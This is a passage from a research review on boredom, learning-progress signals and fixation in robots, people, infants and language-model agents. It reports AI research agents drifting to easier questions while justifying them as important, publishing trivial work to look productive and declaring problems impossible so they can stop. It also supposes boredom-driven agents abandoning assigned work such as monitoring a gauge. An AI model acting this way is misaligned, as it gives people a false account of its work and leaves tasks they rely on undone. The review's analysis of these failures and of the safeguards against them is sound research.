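with β set to 0.8. The next table applies these formulas to a robot with five behaviours, using the experimenters' settings. Each behaviour starts with a weight of 200, a success adds 1,000, and a failure subtracts 30 until the weight reaches its minimum of 1.

| Experience in this situation | Chance of the favourite behaviour | Ĥ | Chance of boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |
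| One success | 60% | 0.76 | 39% |
| Five successes with the same behaviour | 87% | 0.36 | 71% |
| Ten successes with the same behaviour | 93% | 0.22 | 82% |
| Every behaviour has failed many times | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |

A bored robot uses its world model to plan a short sequence of behaviours that should lead to a more interesting situation, one where Ĥ is high and which it can reach reliably. It then tries the skill again with boredom switched off. If boredom stayed on, a robot that had mastered every situation within reach might keep rearranging the book without ever lifting it. In this case, which Hangl and colleagues call a boredom loop, the boredom signal would itself cause a fixation.

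In a simulation of 1,000 robots with success rates taken from the real robot, those with five behaviours needed 52 attempts to reach 90% success with boredom and 57 without it. With 20 behaviours, they needed 199 attempts with boredom and 217 without it. Boredom helps only if the robot can turn a solved situation into an unsolved one. The real robot could flip open a closed box, for instance, but had no behaviour for closing it again.

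### Mastery and hopelessness

The signal fails when nothing works, as the last row of the table shows. The robot never forms a preference, so its uncertainty stays at the maximum and it tries again four times out of five. Hangl and colleagues acknowledge that high uncertainty can mean either that the robot has not learned anything yet or that there is nothing to learn. Their rule for choosing new situations makes the problem worse, because a bored robot looks for high uncertainty. A hopeless situation that it can easily set up would therefore attract it, much as static attracts an agent rewarded for prediction error.

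An agent that follows learning progress can leave both mastered and hopeless tasks, but it helps to tell them apart, because showing that a task is hopeless takes more attempts than showing that it is mastered. After 20 successes in a row, an agent can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 86%, which is good enough to move on. After 20 failures in a row, it can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 14%. A skill that works one time in ten isn't hopeless, and may be just the one to practise. The agent needs about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%.

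The agent also needs to recheck mastered skills in case it has forgotten them. A task that seemed hopeless is worth retrying once the agent has learned something else that might help, as with CURIOUS, whose simulated arm was slow to begin learning to lift and stack cubes.

People also seem to differ in how bored they get in the two cases. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, asked 25 students to predict numbers between 0 and 100 and to rate their boredom as they played. In one version, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could learn. In another, every number was equally likely. In a third, the screen showed the answer before the students predicted it. The students were most bored when they already had the answer and least bored when they could learn the pattern, with the random numbers in between. Boredom also rose over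 time in all three versions.

The students were therefore more bored when they had nothing left to learn than when learning was impossible. This may be because they could see at once that they had the answer, but needed many rounds to be sure that the numbers had no pattern.

### Goal fatigue

An agent that switches goals on a timer doesn't need to work out why progress has stopped. In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), Muraven proposes that artificial agents should have "goal fatigue". An agent that picks one goal has to suppress its others, or it will be constantly distracted. Muraven suggests that this suppression should weaken over time, making the agent increasingly likely to switch, even if it is making good progress and nothing around it has changed. This is meant to stop an AI system from pursuing one goal to the exclusion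 of everything else.

Goal fatigue does not depend on any measure of learning, so neither static nor an endless supply of encrypted puzzles could delay it. But it interrupts productive work as readily as unproductive work, and it doesn't help the agent choose what to do next. An agent that alternated between two pointless activities would never build up enough fatigue with either to abandon it for good.

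Nobody has built the system that Muraven describes, and he gives no formula for it, though the details would matter. An agent that always chose its most valuable goal would not switch just because it stopped suppressing a less valuable one. To switch, it would also need some randomness in its choices or a growing penalty on its current goal.

The proposal rests on research suggesting that human self-control weakens with use. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, note that several later reviews have challenged this evidence. A fatigue timer might still be useful in a machine, but tests on machines would then have to show that.

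### Boredom as the value of going elsewhere

Agrawal and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their account, boredom tracks an opportunity cost, which is the value of what a person gives up by staying. They add a term to the ordinary value of an action:

total value = Q + VOI

Q is the reward the agent expects from the action, given what it knows. VOI, the value of information, is the extra reward the agent can expect later from what it learns. It is the product of gain, which is how much the information would improve the agent's choices in a given situation, and need, which is how often the agent expects to face that situation again. An agent is bored when another activity has a higher total value than its current one.

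The main example has two options. One always gives 1 point, while the other's value starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at every step, whether or not the agent chooses it. The agent begins with the steady option, and the longer it stays there, the more uncertain the other option's value becomes.

Checking the changing option loses the agent 1 point on average, since it gives up 1 and expects 0. But if the option has risen above 1, the agent can switch to it. One check would improve each later choice by an average of at least 0.25 points after two steps, 0.44 after four, and 1.17 after 16. A check is therefore worthwhile after only two steps if ten choices remain after it, but if only one remains, it is worthwhile after 16 steps and not after four. Agrawal and colleagues note that people also explore more when they have more choices ahead of them.

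The agent gets bored with the steady option because it has grown more uncertain about the alternative, even though the steady option has not become any worse. This explains how an activity can become boring without changing. A measure of progress on that activity alone cannot explain this once progress has reached zero.

The account also handles noise well. Watching static has no value, however surprising each frame may be, because it improves none of the agent's later choices. The drawback is that information has value only if it helps the agent earn reward. An agent with no reward besides its own curiosity would need some other way to decide what its information is for.

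Two further experiments by Geana and colleagues support the idea that boredom depends on alternatives. In the first, 20 students played the same number games but could press a button at any time to start a new one. They stayed longest in the games with a learnable pattern. They quit early in the games with visible answers, although those games gave the most points and the students earned a bonus for their score.

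In the second study, 40 students played a gambling game for 20 minutes, knowing what they would do afterwards. Those who expected to watch an entertaining video rated the game as more boring than those who expected to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. Nobody could leave the game early, so the next activity should have had no effect on how they played. Yet students who were more bored chose the less familiar option more often, at least in the longer rounds.

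These were small studies of students at one university, and opportunity cost is only one of several explanations of boredom. Danckert (2023) proposes that boredom signals a mismatch between what a situation offers and what the person wants and is able to do. Danckert and Gopal add that researchers have done little to directly test the related idea that boredom keeps people between too little and too much information.

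The experiments suggest a risk in designing agents whose boredom depends on their alternatives. An attractive distraction can make useful work look worse to such an agent, even when the agent cannot act on the distraction.

### Leaving just before a breakthrough

All these signals assume that an agent can judge its prospects from its recent experience. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* applies a rule from the study of foraging animals. An animal picking berries should leave a bush once it finds berries there no faster than it would on average elsewhere. The rule works well when returns fall steadily, as they do on a bush and did on source B in the earlier example.

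Learning does not always follow this pattern. In an extreme case called grokking, a neural network memorizes its training examples early but does no better than chance on new ones. Its performance on new examples stays flat for a long time, then rises sharply as it learns the general rule. During the plateau, the training error is already close to zero and the error on new examples barely changes, so an agent that measured its progress by either would conclude that it had nothing more to gain.

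The right amount of patience depends on how long breakthroughs take, which the agent usually does not know. Suppose it faces ten tasks that all look the same. Five are impossible. The other five show no progress until the agent succeeds, which takes 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours respectively. The agent works on each task until it succeeds or runs out of patience.

| Patience per task | Tasks solved | Total hours | Hours per solved task |
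|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0 | 50 | – |
| 10 hours | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 hours | 2 | 190 | 95 |
| 40 hours | 3 | 350 | 117 |
| 80 hours | 4 | 630 | 158 |
| 160 hours | 5 | 1,110 | 222 |
| 320 hours | 5 | 1,910 | 382 |

An agent that gives up on each task after five hours solves nothing, while one that keeps trying for 320 hours solves all five solvable tasks but spends 800 more hours than necessary on the impossible ones. If there are plenty of similar tasks, a 20-hour limit is the most efficient. If only these ten matter, the agent needs a 160-hour limit. If the five solvable tasks each took 150 hours, an agent with a 20-hour limit would work for 200 hours and solve none of them.

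Leaving a task does much less harm if the agent can come back. Suppose it spends 10 hours on each task, then keeps returning to the unsolved ones, each time doubling the total time it has spent on each. If it keeps what it has learned, it solves all five tasks in 1,110 hours, the same as the agent with 160 hours of patience, and has its first success within the first 100 hours. If it has to start from scratch at each return, it needs 2,120 hours, almost twice as long. That extra time may be worthwhile for an agent that does not know how long breakthroughs take, because it never gives up on a task permanently.

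A better measure of progress would also help. Muraven writes that feedback can lag behind real progress and suggests that an agent reward itself for small steps toward its goal. SAGG-RIAC similarly gives credit for near misses. But someone has to know which small steps lead to the goal, and an agent may find it easier to collect these rewards than to finish.

### Research agents that drift to easier questions

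Language-model research agents face this trade-off without a built-in boredom signal. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies such agents in Station, a simulated scientific community. Six agents choose their own questions, run experiments, exchange messages and publish papers for one another to read. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent takes one turn per tick.

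The researchers gave the agents the main question of a recently published paper and the materials needed to study it, but withheld the paper's findings and blocked web access. They then counted how many of the findings the agents rediscovered.

With no score to guide them, the agents tended to move to easier questions and justify them as important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best. In one task, the agents were supposed to study how a type of neural network represents time, but they often worked on improving the network's memory instead, since that gave them a number to increase. They recovered only 41.9% of the findings on that task.

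Du and Chung added two mechanisms to make the agents more persistent:

- **A supervisor.** One agent stops doing research and monitors the others. Each of them has to propose a direction and commit to it for at least 60 ticks. If an agent runs into bugs or negative results and asks to change direction early, the supervisor has to refuse unless the work has become impossible. It may not suggest directions of its own.
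- **Periodic reflection.** Every 50 ticks, each agent has to review its work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. GPT-5.5 writes all these reviews, whichever model the agent normally runs on.

To measure the effect, they removed both mechanisms and repeated one task, which was to find out whether a network that plays a box-pushing game forms internal plans.

| | With both mechanisms | Without either |
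|---|---|---|
| Findings recovered | 75.8% | 57.9% |
| Average length of a research project | 67.0 ticks | 55.5 ticks |

Du and Chung count 11 findings in the original paper, so the difference is about two findings. The largest drop was in findings that required the agents to build on earlier results. Without the mechanisms, agents often detected signs of planning inside the network but did not test whether changing those signs would change the network's plans.

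In 71.7% of 92 cases, the agent's next experiments after a review deepened or checked what it was already doing. A review could also redirect the agent. One agent had been studying how the network keeps track of walls, which never move. After a review pointed out that this had little to do with planning, the agent applied the same method to the boxes.

This is encouraging evidence for enforced persistence, but it comes from one task with three runs in each condition. Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms together, so it is unclear which one helped. The projects were longer partly because the supervisor forbids short ones. The reviews might have helped for reasons unrelated to persistence, such as bringing in a different model's judgement.

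The timing of the discoveries is also puzzling. Agents with both mechanisms had recovered 72.4% of the findings by tick 100, more than the other group had after 300. Each agent spends its first 20 ticks in isolation, so it could have completed at most one full commitment by then. The remaining 200 ticks added only 3.4 percentage points, so on this measure a single period of commitment brought nearly all the benefit. The agents may have made other discoveries in those 200 ticks, but the score counts only findings from the original paper.

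Persistence did not make the agents good at choosing what to pursue either. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5. The author said they focused too much on minor details.

Du and Chung were evidently worried about fixation as well as early quitting. The instructions for the reviews warn about "attractor tasks", which absorb an agent's effort but seldom lead to discoveries:

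- trying to prove formally that a method fails when most researchers already suspect it does
- building one diagnostic or auditing tool after another
- making small changes to the best existing method after many others have tried the same

Other review questions are whether an agent keeps repeating an experiment with slightly different settings, publishes trivial papers to look productive, or declares a problem impossible so it can stop.

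Many of these tasks would satisfy a progress signal, since each new tool works and each small change may improve a score. An agent rewarded for measurable progress would probably be drawn to them more strongly, because progress is slowest to appear on hard questions. The supervisor's rule has the opposite weakness. It would hold an agent to a hopeless direction for 60 ticks, a fifth of the run and at least 40% of the time any one agent may stay in Station.

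### Abandoning assigned work

None of these experiments tested whether a boredom signal would make an AI agent drop a job that someone had given it, but the designs suggest that it could. Muraven intends his agent to sometimes leave a more important goal for a less important one. Hangl and colleagues' robot is most likely to refuse the tasks it does best. That makes sense during play, when it would learn nothing from another success, but a robot that refused four out of five of the jobs it had mastered would be of little use at work.

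Much useful work offers nothing to learn. An agent that watches a pressure gauge may see the same reading for months, but it has to notice when the reading changes. Suppose watching the gauge earns 1 point an hour, while exploring a database earns a task reward of 0.2 and an intrinsic reward of 0.9. The database's total of 1.1 is higher, so the agent would leave the gauge and explore the database until the intrinsic reward fell below 0.8. The students who gave up points to escape a game they could play perfectly made a similar choice.

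A larger task reward reduces this risk but also weakens the boredom signal everywhere else. It may be safer to limit what boredom can change. Muraven describes goals as a hierarchy in which an agent that makes no progress should look for another route to the same goal, and should be less willing to drop higher goals. An agent could then get bored with a method or a line of enquiry without being free to abandon the assignment.

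Another possible safeguard, used in Station, is to require an agent to get the supervisor's approval before changing direction during a commitment. A boredom signal could work the same way, prompting the agent to report that it has stopped making progress and leaving the decision to whoever assigned the work. That person would have to judge whether the agent was stuck or close to a breakthrough, with much the same evidence as the agent had.

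## Do people and infants follow learning progress?

Designers of curious agents often take human curiosity as a model, as Lidayan, Du and colleagues note in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025). If people explore by following learning progress, that is some reason to expect the signal to work outside the laboratory. Otherwise, the case for using it rests only on theory and machine tests.

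*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* traces the learning-progress account of human curiosity to AI and robotics. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who helped design the IAC robot, also co-wrote the main experiment on adults. The human and machine evidence is therefore less independent than it may look.

### Monsters with predictable tastes

In that experiment, reported in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose what to learn. They recruited 400 people online, paid each $1 regardless of their results, and analysed the choices of 382. On every trial, a person picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

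In the easiest family, one visible feature varied and determined the food. In the second, two features varied but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on a combination of both. In the fourth, although the instructions did not reveal it, the computer picked the food at random each time, so nobody could do better than guess.

Everyone completed 15 compulsory trials with each family and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 only to complete the trials. The table shows how each group divided its free choices.

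| Family | Told to learn | Given no goal |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Second | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hardest learnable | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people told to learn spent the most time on the random family, where learning was impossible. They were also more ambitious in general, and 88 of the 196 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 people without a goal. Someone who wants to learn everything has a reason to persist with the random family, because a family with no rule looks the same as one whose rule is hard to find.

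Ten and colleagues then asked what could predict each choice. They gave each family a value that combined the person's recent success with their recent progress:

U = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP

PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 trials with that family. LP is the absolute difference between the shares correct in the first ten and the last nine of those trials. The model assumes that people usually pick families with higher values. The researchers fitted the weights to each person's choices. A negative w_PC means the person prefers families they often get wrong, while a positive w_LP means they prefer families where their success rate is changing.

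The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. The weights also helped to explain who wasted time on the random family. People driven mainly by low success chose it more and more after about 80 trials, because their success there never rose. Of these people, 35% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64% of the people driven mainly by progress.

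This is good evidence that recent changes in success help predict what people choose, but weaker evidence that people generally seek progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of more than 0.6 in both. Many people must therefore have had negative weights, which means they preferred families where their success was steady. Ten and colleagues also classified people as progress-driven from their choices, so some other trait, such as attentiveness, could explain both the choices and the better learning.

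Chance alone can also register as progress on their measure. Someone who guesses in the random family will show an average "progress" of about 0.14. A person who followed this formula exactly would therefore prefer the random family to a mastered one in which they never made a mistake, because their progress there would be zero.

*Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer, 2021) tried 16 combinations of four factors: success, uncertainty, and the recent change in each. The combination that most often came out best included success and both kinds of change. This second analysis reused data from 159 people in the original group without a goal, so it refines the first result but does not replicate it.

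Other experiments suggest that both novelty and learning progress guide exploration. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, adults became more likely to leave an environment as their progress in it declined. Their choice of where to go next depended on both how new a place looked and how much progress they could expect there. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that both factors also influenced 102 children playing a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. All the characters followed learnable patterns, so the game did not test whether following progress keeps children away from noise.

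### What holds an infant's attention

Researchers gauge what infants want to learn by measuring how long they look or listen. In *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain' by attending more to learnable than unlearnable linguistic patterns*, Gerken, Balcomb and Minton (2011) played Russian words to 17-month-olds from mostly English-speaking homes. The words belonged to two groups, each with its own pair of endings. In the learnable list, some of the words also had a marker before the ending that showed their group. The other list had no markers, and earlier studies had found that neither infants nor adults could work out the groups without them.

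Each trial lasted until the infant looked away from the screen for two seconds. The experiment ended once the infant's attention fell below half its initial level. Infants listened to the learnable list for an average of 150 seconds and to the other list for 84 seconds.

A second experiment tested whether the infants simply liked the sound of the markers. Gerken and colleagues swapped the endings between the two groups of words, which produced a new language that was just as regular. They then mixed it with the original, so that any word could take any ending. Infants listened to the new language for 115 seconds and to the mixture for 64.

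An earlier study had found signs of learning in infants of this age only after about 150 seconds of listening. Something must have kept the infants interested before they had found the full pattern. Gerken and colleagues propose that it was the infants' sense of their own progress, which might track something like compression progress.

But they did not test whether these infants had learned anything. Each condition included only 15 infants, and the mixture contained twice as many words as the list they compared it with. In the second experiment, they excluded 23 infants who cried or became fussy before their attention had fallen far enough, and kept 30.

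Such small studies warrant caution. In *ManyBabies 3*, 30 laboratories tested 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months for a different ability, learning abstract rules, which an influential earlier study had reported. They found no overall effect. Nobody has tested Gerken and colleagues' result on that scale.

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 7- and 8-month-olds a box that opened repeatedly and sometimes had a toy inside. A statistical model calculated how surprising each event should be, given what the infant had already seen. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. The effect was small and barely statistically significant when 42 infants watched one box, but much larger when 30 infants watched three boxes.

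In the one-box experiment, infants looked longest at events that carried about 1.25 bits of information. Many accounts of learning progress cite this result, but surprise is not the same as progress. A fair coin gives 1 bit on every toss, so an infant who wanted a moderate amount of surprise could watch coin tosses indefinitely without making any progress.

A 2020 experiment by Francesco Poli and colleagues came closer to separating the two. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity in Early Childhood*. On each trial, 8-month-olds saw a shape in the centre of a screen and then again in one of four places around it. One place was always the most likely, with a probability of 60%, 80% or 100%. The researchers calculated how surprising each appearance was and how much information an ideal learner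 would gain from it. This information gain best predicted how long infants looked. They tended to look away when there was little left to learn.

De Boer and colleagues repeated the analysis with more infants. Information gain again predicted looking time and surprise did not, but infants also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable. They also found a link between an infant's sensitivity to information gain and IQ at age three and a half, but only when they fitted a flexible curve, not in the straight-line analysis they had planned in advance.

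These results fit learning progress better than a simple preference for surprise. But every sequence had a pattern, and none lasted longer than 15 trials, or about a minute, so the infants had no chance to get stuck on pure noise. Whether infants look away may also depend on what else is in the room, as the opportunity-cost account of boredom would predict.

### Fifty pictures in random order

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, gave adults a task much more like a noisy television. Each person saw a picture with three disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and two others were traps that led back to the start of the path. From the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a set of 50 other pictures. In that set, one disk always led back to the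 path, and the other two led to another random picture in the set.

Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that the path would almost certainly take them to the same one every time. The researchers chose that goal at random. After the first success, each of the 57 people in the analysis could go straight back to the goal they had found or look for a better one.

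Those who had found the 2-franc goal spent a lot of time among the random pictures, and their searches were about as long in the last round as in the second. Some of those who had found the 4-franc goal, the best reward, also kept visiting the random pictures. Getting lost is an unlikely explanation, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole path from memory.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of this behaviour. Three added an intrinsic reward to the money, either for novelty (pictures the person had rarely seen), information gain or surprise, and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. The novelty model explained the behaviour best in all three groups, followed by the information gain model. An ideal information-seeking agent would eventually learn that the 50 pictures appear in random order and lose interest in them.

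The researchers compare the random pictures to switching between television channels or scrolling through social media. They describe the model, which has about 30 adjustable numbers, as a summary of behaviour that may not reflect how people think. In the last round, the model predicted just over 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% by chance.

Not all of this behaviour was fixation, since people with the 2-franc goal had good reason to search. A better goal could have been hidden among the random pictures. The 4-franc group gives clearer evidence of fixation, but it contained only 17 people. Modirshanechi and colleagues had excluded three others from this group as inattentive because they took more than three times the average number of steps. If those three were absorbed by the pictures, excluding them made the problem look smaller than it was.

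### Why the two results differ

Learning progress played a role in participants' choices in the monster experiment, whereas participants in the picture maze persistently sought novelty. Several differences between the two studies could explain this.

| | Monster families | Picture maze |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn, or none given | To find goals worth money |
| Feedback | After every guess | None until a goal appeared |
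| Random part | Monsters that differed in two features, with unpredictable tastes | 50 different pictures in unpredictable order |
| Explanations compared | Success and change in success | Novelty, information gain and surprise |

How people explore probably depends on their purpose. *Novelty is not surprise*, which reports an earlier maze experiment, argues that visiting unfamiliar places is a natural way to look for a reward people know exists. If the experimenters had asked people for an accurate map, seeking uncertainty might have made more sense.

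The kind of randomness may matter just as much. In 100 steps, a person sees each of the 50 pictures about twice, so the pictures stay fairly new. The random monsters soon look familiar, even though their tastes remain unpredictable. Someone who seeks novelty would therefore stay with the pictures and get bored with the monsters.

Neither experiment compared novelty and progress on equal terms. Ten and colleagues checked that success and progress still mattered when they added familiarity to their model. In the maze, information gain measured what people learned about where each disk led, which differs from progress at finding goals. Modirshanechi and colleagues nevertheless expect their conclusion to apply to other measures that shrink as an agent's world model improves, including progress.

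The infant studies are harder to compare with either. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a review by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, distinguishes automatically turning toward something new or surprising from deliberately seeking information. Infants' looking time could reflect some of both.

The experiments suggest that people respond to novelty, difficulty and progress, and that the weight they give each depends on the task. Adults in both experiments also spent a lot of time on something random. Human curiosity therefore gives only modest support to the idea that a progress signal prevents fixation. People who follow progress seem to avoid noise better than people who seek difficulty, but many people don't follow progress consistently.

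### Does getting worse make people curious?

Psychologists also disagree about how to define progress. A 2024 review by Poli and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* presented learning progress as a key mechanism of curiosity and used the signed version, which implies that people should avoid activities they are getting worse at.

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, replied in the *European Journal of Neuroscience* that a decline should attract as much exploration as an improvement. Engineers already use absolute progress to send agents back to skills they are losing. Chartouny and colleagues argue that it also describes people better, and cite three findings:

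- When a task suddenly changed, people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials, then slowly fell back to 5%.
- Infants explore objects more after the objects have behaved in a surprising way.
- In an arithmetic task, absolute progress explained people's choices and the size of their pupils better than signed progress did.

Only the third finding comes from a direct comparison of the two formulas. The first two could also be explained by surprise, or by people noticing that their old answers no longer work. The monster experiment can't settle the dispute either, because its model used absolute progress from the start.

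Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments that test several definitions of learning progress on the same task. To decide between the definitions, an experiment would need activities with different histories but the same current difficulty. For example, people could practise three activities equally often until they succeeded 60% of the time at each.

| Activity | Earlier success | Current success | Signed progress | Clipped progress | Absolute progress |
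|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 40% | 60% | +20 | 20 | 20 |
| Getting worse | 80% | 60% | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three definitions predict that people will like the improving activity. People who follow signed progress should like the worsening activity least, those who follow clipped progress should like it as much as the steady one, and those who follow absolute progress should like it as much as the improving one. Current difficulty and familiarity are equal across the activities, so neither could explain a preference.

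Surprise would be harder to rule out, because someone who expects to succeed 80% of the time will find the extra errors surprising. Ten and colleagues suggest measuring surprise separately by asking people during a task how likely they think each outcome is. A fourth activity with random feedback and the same 60% success rate would show whether people mistake chance fluctuations for progress.

### Adults, children and agents in the same game

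The monsters and pictures are much simpler than most places people explore. Lidayan and colleagues used Crafter, the game in which OMNI's agent practised its tasks. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes. They were not told what to achieve and saw no score. The researchers also trained agents for a million steps, some with intrinsic rewards and others with a reward designed for the game.

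Adults explored better than the intrinsically motivated agents on all five of the study's measures, which included the number of different achievements and the share of the map covered. The researchers then compared the players' achievements with three quantities:

- **Entropy** measures how varied the player's situations were.
- **Empowerment** measures how much control the player's actions have over what happens next. If each of four buttons reliably does something different, empowerment is 2 bits. If no button has any effect, as with static that ignores the controls, it is zero.
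- **Information gain** was an estimate of how much the player learned from each action.

Adults and children with more achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but not consistently higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a better guide early in exploration, and control later.

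This result is weak evidence about learning progress, because the study did not measure what players had learned. It estimated information gain from log(1 + N), where N is the number of times a player had tried an action in a given situation. The first try adds 0.69 and the hundredth adds 0.01, whether or not the player learns anything from them. The measure is therefore closer to a novelty bonus based on visit counts. As the researchers point out, a player can score highly by trying many actions that do nothing.

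The correlations also do not show what the players were trying to do. A player's situation included the items they were carrying, so anyone who collected and made more things automatically encountered more varied situations. Total empowerment was a sum over all situations, so it could rise for the same reason. High entropy and empowerment may therefore result from successful exploration, whatever motivated it.

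While playing, children talked to themselves about twice as much as adults did, and the children who devoted more of this talk to goals, such as getting meat or mining stone, explored more successfully. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Stating a goal may help a child explore, but a child who is doing well may also have more goals to talk about.

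## Do these signals help language-model agents that run for a long time?

The robots and game-playing agents described so far learned by adjusting the weights of a network, but most language-model agents in use do not. A developer trains the model beforehand. The agent then repeatedly reads a record of what has happened, uses the model to choose an action such as running a command, and adds the result to the record. The weights don't change during this process, so anything the agent learns has to go into that record or into files it keeps.

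The usual ways of measuring learning progress don't work for a language-model agent whose weights stay fixed while it runs. γ-Progress, for example, compares an older copy of a network with a newer one, and the two copies would be identical. MAGELLAN avoids this problem by continuing to train its language model. Without such training, signs of progress have to come from other sources, such as passing tests, completed subtasks, new findings in the agent's notes, or the agent's own account of how it is doing. Fixation also becomes easier to see, because the agent repeats a command or restates a plan that has already failed.

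### How often agents repeat themselves

Government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested two openly released models on hacking puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, call them Model E and Model F and count two kinds of fixation:

- **Repetitive action** means calling the same tool with exactly the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns.
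- **Stagnant reasoning** means that two consecutive pieces of reasoning have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. This is the number of words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If two plans each use 20 different words and share 18 of them, their similarity is 18/22, or 82%.

Intercode and Cybench, in the table, are two collections of puzzles. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

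| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with repetitive action | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Failed Cybench runs that reached the token limit | About 81% | 19% |
| Puzzles solved, Intercode | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Puzzles solved, Cybench | 10.5% | 8.2% |

Model E got stuck far more often than Model F, yet it solved more puzzles. Its persistence probably doesn't explain the advantage, because doubling its budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra solutions. Model E scored much lower on puzzles where it made many redundant tool calls. Loops may cause failure, or an agent may start to loop when it has no good ideas left.

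Some agents were trying to do something impossible. On one puzzle, which both models failed in all ten attempts, an agent tried to download a file that its test environment could not reach. In another run, an agent tried to give up because its tools had stopped responding, but the tool for giving up didn't work either, so it announced the same decision on the next turn. Error messages suggesting a fault in the environment appeared in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. Giving up may therefore have been more reasonable than it looks, although Seah and colleagues believe other approaches could still have solved these puzzles.

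Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use a different definition. Writing aₜ for the tool call at step t and oₜ for its result, a step is a loop if

(aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some earlier step i

In one run, an agent was counting clusters of servers on a grid. It asked three times for the next unvisited server without marking it as visited, so it got the same answer each time.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could read its full history. Long-running agents often replace older history with a summary because a model can read only a limited amount at once. With summaries, the rate rose to 57.3%. To test whether forgetting was responsible, Chen and colleagues took 300 summarized histories and either kept or deleted the record of the latest completed call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Forgetting is only part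 of the explanation, because in a quarter of runs with summaries the agent repeated a call whose exact text it could still read.

Stronger models also loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the Station experiments, failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Its loop rate was 2.9 times as high when it worked from summaries as when it had the full history. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the summary group included only runs long enough to need a summary. Developers have since released stronger models, so these percentages don't describe the best agents of late 2026.

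More randomness is not a reliable cure for fixation. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that noisier observations were associated with fewer loops in an agent solving a mechanical puzzle, and that moderate noise was associated with more frequent success. In the joint tests, making Model E choose its words more randomly gave it about 2.4 times as many distinct tool calls, but its score fell by 39%.

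### Loops built into the software

An agent can also run forever because nobody programmed it to stop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects searched.

In one project, a planner asks a language model for a plan. If the answer is too badly formed to parse, the planner discards the parsing error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. In another, an assistant that receives an empty answer adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Each attempt lengthens the conversation and adds to the cost.

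The researchers looked for missing limits in code and deliberately left out agents that have a limit but make no progress before reaching it, so the 0.7% is not an estimate of how often agents get stuck. Popular agent software already offers such limits, but developers may leave them out or put them in the wrong place. For example, a ten-turn limit on an inner task doesn't stop an outer loop from restarting that task indefinitely.

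### What the safeguards detect

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends setting a maximum number of steps, such as 50, and interrupting the agent when it makes the same call k times or when its state has not changed for k steps.

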